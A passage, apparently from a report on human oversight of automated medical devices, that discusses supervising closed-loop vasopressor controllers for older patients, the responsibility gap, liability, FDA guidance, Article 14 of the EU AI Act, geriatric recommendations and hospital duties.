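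Finally, the supervisor must not have too many patients. The intensive care trials of the norepinephrine controller had an investigator in the unit for each patient, so they do not show that one nurse could safely supervise six patients' controllers at once. If each controller needed three checks an hour and each check took four minutes, checking five patients would take a nurse the whole hour.

The same arithmetic applies to slower decisions. Suppose an agent proposes 10 medicine changes a year for each of 1,000 patients. Reviewing them would take a clinician 500 hours a year at three minutes each, or almost 1,700 hours at 10 minutes each, which is roughly a full-time job. If a health system allows only three minutes, clinicians may approve changes without much scrutiny. This is another reason to require their approval mainly for frail patients.

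Machines are better than people at sustained monitoring. *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery* notes that computers do not tire, while clinicians often follow complex fluid protocols no more than half the time, even in studies. The paper leaves clinicians to choose the targets and decide which patients should be treated under the protocol. Hospitals should give supervisors a few such decisions to make instead of having them watch a screen for hours.

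### The responsibility gap

Suppose a supervisor could not have caught an error. Some philosophers argue that nobody may then be responsible for the harm. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow developed a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known enough to prevent it.
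2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that it cannot suffer, so nobody could punish it.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Sparrow added that people should not wage war with weapons for whose killings nobody can answer, and concluded that using them would be unethical.

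The second step does not fit most of the devices in earlier sections, because they follow rules that people wrote. Nobody can predict exactly how a particular patient will respond, but the same is true of an ordinary prescription, and doctors remain responsible for prescribing with care.

The step is more plausible for learned policies and language models, since even their developers may be unable to say why a system chose a particular dose. But a hospital that deploys such a system knows it will sometimes be wrong. Even if nobody could have foreseen the specific error, the hospital can be responsible for accepting that risk, for the limits it set and for whether anyone was watching. The owner of a dangerous dog is similarly responsible for a bite without having predicted when it would happen.

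A defender of the argument could reply that a hospital might take every reasonable precaution and a patient might still die from an unforeseeable error. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Medicine already has such cases, for example when a patient with no known allergies dies from a first dose of an antibiotic. The family is still owed an explanation, and someone can owe them compensation without having done wrong. The remaining gap is mainly in blame, and deciding in advance who will investigate, explain and compensate seems a better response to it than forgoing a device that saves lives.

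### Control that is more than nominal

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for preventing such gaps. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

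Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to approve each action, so a defibrillator can satisfy both. Its clinician understands the settings, and the shocks serve the patient's wish to survive a dangerous rhythm. If the patient is dying and no longer wants shocks, the device fails the tracking condition unless someone turns them off. A blood-pressure controller also fails that condition if it keeps raising the dose in a patient who has refused prolonged organ support. It fails the tracing condition if nobody on duty understands it.

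The account gives hospitals two useful questions but no measurements. Relatives and doctors may disagree about which reasons a device should respond to, and a hospital could claim to meet the tracing condition by naming a responsible doctor who has only completed an online course. The practical needs described above are easier to check.

A named supervisor may also be blamed for a system she could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

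One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they had rarely flown by hand at high altitude. They received much of the blame. A nurse could be in a similar position if a controller lost its signal and she had to take over an infusion she had not adjusted for months.

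Elish's idea does not excuse every supervisor. If a nurse had recent training and time to respond but ignored a clear alarm and a contradictory cuff reading, she deserves much of the blame. If she had six patients and one misleading screen, whoever designed her job deserves most of the blame.

### Who is legally liable

The law has no general category for harm by a medical machine, so patients must rely on existing rules. In the United States, a patient who sues a clinician for negligence must show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused the injury. Neither following nor rejecting the software's advice is a complete defence. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for instance if it failed to maintain the equipment or train its staff.

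A patient can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but the Supreme Court greatly restricted such claims in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). It held that if a device has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, federal law bars state-law claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements. Pacemakers, defibrillators and brain stimulators generally go through that review. Patients may still have a claim if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by departing from the approved manufacturing process. Manufacturers generally lack this protection for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing products, as it did with UpDoc's insulin software.

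In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. Patients still have to prove the defect and its link to the injury, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, so national law still largely governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals.

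Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, and it is uncertain how they would treat an agent that changes prescriptions by itself. In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old patient suffers bowel damage after a blocked arterial line led a controller to triple her norepinephrine. Her lawyers could argue that the manufacturer should have built in a check for implausible readings, that the hospital gave one nurse too many patients, or that the nurse ignored an alarm. All three claims could succeed together. To assess them, a court would need a record of each reading, dose, alarm and override, with its time and the software version in use. The patient was sedated and cannot describe what happened, so without those records the nurse's account may be the only one.

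## What law, geriatricians and older patients ask of human oversight

Courts examine a machine's design and supervision only after a patient has been harmed, but regulators can examine the design beforehand. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices gives the most detailed advice on devices like the norepinephrine controller. Its recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements. The law does require manufacturers to verify that a device meets its specifications and to validate that it meets its users' needs. The guidance explains how they could do this for a machine that adjusts treatment by itself.

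### What the FDA recommends for closed loops

The FDA groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. Patients respond differently to the same drug, and each patient's response changes as a disease progresses or doctors add other medicines. Devices have noisy signals, delays, lost connections and security flaws. A blood pressure monitor may be accurate enough for a nurse to read but not accurate enough to control a pump. Users may become complacent, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to take over.

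The FDA also says manufacturers should identify where the device's method differs from accepted care. Its example is a treatment that doctors adjust after assessing the whole patient but the device adjusts from a single measurement. Most of the controllers in earlier sections work this way, and the difference matters most in frail patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to define the intended patients by their diseases, health status and other likely conditions. Frailty would fit under health status, but the list includes neither frailty nor age, so a manufacturer could cover every item without testing anyone over 80.

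The FDA recommends limits on the dose, how fast it changes and the total amount, including drug that the body has not yet responded to. If two loops may treat the same patient, manufacturers should study how they affect each other. The guidance's example is one loop controlling blood pressure and another controlling depth of anaesthesia.

The screen should show the current drug rate and the total given so far. It should also warn staff when the pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

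When the device enters a fallback mode, such as running the pump at a predetermined rate after a sensor comes loose, it should show the user why, how much drug it has given, how the vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter what they gave by hand in the meantime. Suppose a controller was giving 4 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when its sensor failed, and a nurse then raised the rate to 9 because the patient was bleeding. If the controller restarted at 4, the patient's blood pressure could collapse.

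One recommendation is that if the instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. A manufacturer that followed this advice could not deal with a known hazard simply by writing "monitor the patient closely" in the manual.

The final guidance keeps the draft's advice on rehearsing failures and on testing some devices in a clinical setting. In clinical studies, manufacturers should record faults, switches to fallback mode and how users responded. Training should also teach users how to recognise when the controller is close to its limits and how to leave automatic mode.

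The guidance sets no pass mark for any of this. If all 15 nurses in a simulator test notice a blocked arterial line, up to about 18% of all nurses could still miss it, at the 95% confidence level. The FDA also makes no specific recommendations for designing clinical studies, so manufacturers have to agree on a design with the agency case by case.

### Advice to doctors, and software that changes

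The FDA treats advice differently from control. Under a 2016 US law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

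A blood-pressure controller cannot qualify, because it analyses a signal and acts on it. An AI agent that tells patients to change their heart failure medicines cannot qualify either, because its advice goes to patients. A learned sepsis policy that only advises doctors comes closer, but it would probably fail the last condition, because a doctor at the bedside can't check a recommendation based on thousands of earlier patients and 48 variables.

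The condition on independent review assumes that the professional has time and knows what the software left out. A surgeon may need only a minute to check a warning about two interacting drugs, but checking whether an 88-year-old should start a third blood pressure medicine may require a conversation with her daughter.

Learned software may also change after the FDA has authorised it. Manufacturers normally need a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, so that the company can make the changes in the plan without applying again. In non-binding guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a company describe the planned changes, the tests each must pass and the likely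 effects on benefit and risk.

For example, a plan could let a company use newer hospital records to retrain a rule that advises when to start vasopressin, if the new version performed no worse in patients over 80. The company would need a new authorisation to let the rule control the pump automatically. Hospitals should still find out about each new version before it is used on patients, because staff may have learned to watch for the old version's mistakes.

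### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Whether this covers a vasopressor pump depends on how the company made its controller. The act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A pump that runs on a hand-written proportional-integral formula therefore probably falls outside the act.

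The boundary between what counts as AI and what doesn't is not sharp. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, includes expert systems in its list of AI technologies for the bodies that will assess compliance. Yet of the two similar rule-based controllers on the pig-based rig, the law might treat only the one with fitted parameters as AI, even though an overdose from either would be equally dangerous.

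European law places closed-loop treatment devices in the highest risk class for medical devices, which requires assessment by an outside body. An AI system that controls such a device is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. The table applies Article 14 of the Act to a hypothetical pump with a learned controller.

| Clause | Requirement | Application to the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The bedside screen shows the pressure, target, dose and current mode |
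| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse | The company plans for a nurse who silences a dose alarm |
| 14(3) | Oversight matches the risk, autonomy and setting. The company builds it in, specifies measures for the hospital, or both | The company builds in a dose ceiling and specifies how many pumps one nurse may supervise |
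| 14(4)(a) | Supervisors can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Staff know how a damped arterial line affects the dose |
| 14(4)(b) | Supervisors can stay aware of automation bias | Staff practise with faults, and the screen shows a cuff reading beside the catheter reading |
| 14(4)(c) | Supervisors can interpret the output correctly | The display helps staff judge whether a rising dose reflects bleeding or a sensor fault |
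| 14(4)(d) | Supervisors can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | A doctor can choose manual control for any patient |
| 14(4)(e) | Supervisors can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop button leaves a safe infusion running and calls for help |
| 14(5) | Two people confirm identifications by certain biometric systems | Does not apply |

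Article 14 does not require a person to approve each dose, so on-the-loop supervision can be enough. For this pump, the safe state in Article 14(4)(e) would be a fallback infusion, for the reasons given earlier.

The article does less to ensure that oversight works. Clause 14(4) obliges the company to *enable* supervisors to do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not set a share of errors that they must catch. The studies of wrong advice suggest that doctors can know about automation bias and still follow a machine's mistakes. The FDA asks for test results, which is more demanding, but this is only a recommendation.

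Article 14 also focuses more on how the machine operates than on its purpose. A pump could meet every requirement in the table while holding a blood pressure that requires more organ support than the patient wanted. The reference to fundamental rights in Article 14(2) might cover such a case, but the ordinary law of consent protects patients more clearly.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the hospital as the organisation that uses the system. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if the system may present a risk, suspend its use and inform the company and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Hospitals should keep an injured patient's logs much longer, since a lawsuit may begin years later.

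### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July, they will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the original date as 2 August 2027. The MedTech Europe *AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives 2 August 2026, which was the date for other kinds of high-risk AI.

Medical devices must still comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. Lawmakers moved machinery, by contrast, to a group of products to which only a few articles of the act apply directly (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

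The amendments still leave room to reduce this overlap. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. It could therefore reduce Article 14's requirements for a pump before they apply, but it cannot use this power to reduce the hospital's duties under Article 26, which is outside that range.

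Systems lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. A company that has sold even one pump of a given model by then can keep selling that model, and the exemption also covers hospitals that use it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, but it is unclear whether this deadline applies to every publicly run hospital.

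The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but it could discourage improvements. A company might put off a major redesign that would make its pump safer for frail patients, because the redesign would bring the pump under the full rules. Until a pump comes under those rules, hospitals can write the main points of Articles 14 and 26 into their purchase contracts.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a further change that would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. If lawmakers then treated devices as they now treat machinery, Article 14 would apply to the pump only through requirements that they added to device law. Hospitals should not plan as if this proposal were already law.

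Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's training and the people on whom they will use the system. The amendments weakened this duty. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but now no employer has to guarantee any particular level. A hospital that offers a general online course may therefore comply without knowing whether its nurses can take over an infusion.

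### What the American Geriatrics Society recommends

None of these rules is specific to old age, but the American Geriatrics Society published a position statement on generative AI in the care of older people on 21 July 2026. *AGS Releases New Position Statement on Generative AI* (2026) describes it as the first framework of its kind to focus on geriatrics. A working group reviewed the literature and took comments from several of the society's committees, but the statement is expert opinion and is not binding.

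Bharija, Khan and Pavon (2026), in *Generative AI in the care of older adults*, recommend keeping a clinician in the loop and using AI to support, not replace, clinical judgement and the relationship with the patient. They want developers to validate AI in older populations, using outcomes that matter at that age. They want health systems to monitor it before, during and after deployment, and to establish who is accountable.

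Their main reason is that the hardest parts of geriatric care may be rare in the data used to train these systems. Examples include discussing goals of care, seeking consent in a way that accounts for a patient's capacity, stopping unnecessary medicines, and assessing function and cognition in people with several illnesses. They also warn of errors of omission. A model trained mostly on records of doctors starting drugs may seldom suggest stopping one, and a clinician who only checks its suggestions may not notice the omission.

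When seeking consent from a patient with early dementia, a clinician should take account of her capacity and not rely on a signature alone. The clinician should choose a time when she thinks clearly, ask her to explain in her own words what the software will do, and revisit her consent if her memory worsens. If she can no longer decide, her surrogate should receive the same explanation of the software.

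The statement covers generative AI, mainly language models, including agents that can start clinical actions. It therefore applies to the conversational part of the heart failure agents in ADVOCATE, where its call for a clinician in the loop conflicts with the programme's aim of moving clinicians onto the loop. It does not cover pacemakers, most brain stimulators or a proportional-integral controller, and it could not sensibly be applied to them word for word because clinicians cannot approve each heartbeat. But its call for testing in older people with suitable outcomes is just as reasonable for those devices, and few of the trials in earlier sections would meet it.

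### What staff and older people in Ulm would delegate

Researchers in Ulm, Germany, sought the views of people who would use such systems or receive care with their help. Their project, SURGE-Ahead, is developing software for surgical wards that have no geriatrician. The software collects laboratory results, diagnoses and assessments of mobility, cognition and medicines. It gives evidence-based advice and suggests where a patient should go after discharge, but does not control any treatment.

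Denkinger (2024), in *Expectations and Requirements of Surgical Staff*, reports interviews held in April 2022 with 15 staff at the university hospital, lasting 14 minutes on average. Eight were doctors, and the others were nurses, physiotherapists and social workers. Staff most wanted help with information, such as an electronic record with a complete view of the patient. Doctors also wanted warnings about drug interactions and support with delirium and discharge. Some staff would have accepted software that showed free beds in rehabilitation hospitals.

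They would not delegate the final decision or the relationship with the patient. Several worried that software would overlook individual circumstances, which one physiotherapist described as "putting patients in a box". Most said they would check the software's suggestions instead of relying on them alone, although two junior doctors saw no risk in using it.

The staff disagreed about what to tell patients. Most thought they should be open about using the software and explain that a person remained responsible. One feared that openness would damage the relationship with the patient, and another proposed not telling patients at all. Not telling them would be hard to defend when the software influences where they will live after leaving hospital.

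Parchmann (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care*, reports on five focus groups held in June and July 2024 with 30 people aged 65 or over. Participants expected faster diagnosis, better recognition of rare diseases and help with language barriers. They also thought the doctor and the software could check each other. Like the staff, they wanted a person to make the final decision, and they asked that decisions take account of the patient's wishes and stage of life.

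Many of the participants' fears resemble problems researchers have found in experiments. They expected doctors to grow used to the software, trust it blindly and lose their clinical intuition, especially under time pressure. One participant imagined five-minute appointments in which the doctor simply pressed a button. Another feared that hospitals would use AI as a reason to hire less qualified staff. Most did not want private companies to finance the system, in case commercial interests influenced its advice.

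Participants also worried that if two doctors use the same software, a patient who seeks a second opinion may just get the software's advice twice. This resembles the problem of two AI agents that share a blind spot. The second doctor could avoid it by reaching a view before looking at the software's advice.

Some participants thought the software would prevent overtreatment, while others expected it to lead to more diagnoses, more tablets and a stronger sense of being ill. Either group could be right, depending on whether the developers reward the software for finding disease or for helping patients live as they wish.

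Patients also differed in how much they wanted to know and decide. Parchmann describes three attitudes. Trusting patients would leave everything to the doctor and claim a right not to know. Proactive patients wanted explanations, access to the system so that they could add missing information, and a right to demand its use. Sceptical patients wanted to review the system's results and to be able to refuse it. Views did not differ much between groups with more and less technical knowledge.

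A single consent form would suit few of these people. A hospital could tell everyone that software will influence or adjust their treatment, who supervises it and how to object, then offer details to those who want them. Patients can exercise a right to refuse the system only if staff can still do its work by hand. Participants expected seriously ill people to be more willing to accept a promising suggestion from AI, which is a reason to discuss its use before planned surgery rather than during a crisis.

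These studies are useful for identifying concerns but not for estimating how common they are. The staff all worked at one hospital, and the interviewers' information sheet did not explain what AI meant. The researchers recruited older participants mainly through mailing lists for people interested in education, and these participants could all follow a group discussion. People who had advanced dementia or were too frail to travel were probably absent. We also can't tell what the participants would think of a machine that acts by itself. Someone who insists that a human make the final decision might still accept a defibrillator if a doctor had explained the settings and would switch off the shocks when asked.

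### Duties a hospital can assign

The table turns these requirements into tasks for a hospital that wants to use an automatic vasopressor pump. A "proposal" is a measure that the evidence supports but none of the laws or guidance above requires.

| Task | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the pump and define which patients it may treat | A committee including an intensive care doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist, an engineer and a geriatrician | Proposal |
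| Obtain consent to treatment | The treating doctor, from the patient or surrogate, except in an emergency | Law |
| Set the target, dose ceiling and time of the next review | The treating doctor | Proposal |
| Give trained supervisors authority and support | Hospital management | EU law from August 2028, for high-risk AI |
| Limit the number of pumps per nurse | The head nurse, who can refuse to start another | Proposal |
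| Suspend an unsafe system and report it | Any nurse can stop one pump; a named doctor can withdraw them all | EU law from August 2028 for high-risk AI; the division of roles is a proposal |
| Record doses, alarms, changes of mode and overrides | The manufacturer builds the log; the hospital keeps it | FDA guidance; EU law from August 2028 for high-risk AI |
| Compare results by age and frailty | A clinician independent of the team that bought the pump | Proposal, in line with the geriatricians' statement |

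The committee should authorise one version of the software for a limited time, such as six months, and list the patient groups for whom evidence is lacking. It might allow the pump in sedated patients after planned surgery but require a consultant's agreement for anyone over 80 or with dementia. The geriatrician should have a vote, because the other members may count a steady blood pressure as success even if patients leave hospital unable to walk.

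Staff need written triggers for withdrawing AI control, since arguing for switching off an expensive system is difficult in the middle of a night shift. For a single patient, triggers could include a cuff reading that does not match the catheter reading, a dose that has reached its maximum, or a new decision to limit treatment. For the whole hospital, they could include an unexplained serious overdose, a recall, an unchecked software update, or a simulator test in which too many nurses miss a fault. The plan should state who will take over the infusions, because returning 10 pumps to manual control at once could overwhelm the ward.

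US law already requires hospitals to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. If it may have caused or contributed to a serious injury, they must tell the manufacturer. These rules apply whether or not the device uses AI. But staff have to consider the device as a possible cause before they can report it, and they might not do so when a frail 90-year-old dies in intensive care.

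The audit should count delirium, falls and loss of independence as well as time on target, and report them separately for patients aged 65 to 79, those aged 80 or over, and those who were frail before they fell ill. An overall figure can hide harm to a small group. In a hypothetical hospital, 900 robust and 100 frail patients receive norepinephrine each year. Before the hospital buys the pump, 3% of the robust patients and 5% of the frail ones have serious complications, or 32 people in all. Afterwards, the rates are 2% and 8%, or 26 people. The hospital would report an improvement, although three more frail patients had serious complications.

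Those three extra cases could also be bad luck. Even if the risk stayed at 5%, a hospital treating 100 frail patients a year would see eight or more complications in about one year in eight. If ten such hospitals pooled their results, they would expect 50 cases among 1,000 frail patients, and 80 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Hospitals should therefore record age, frailty and outcomes in the same way and share the figures. Buyers could require the manufacturer to help with this as a condition of purchase.
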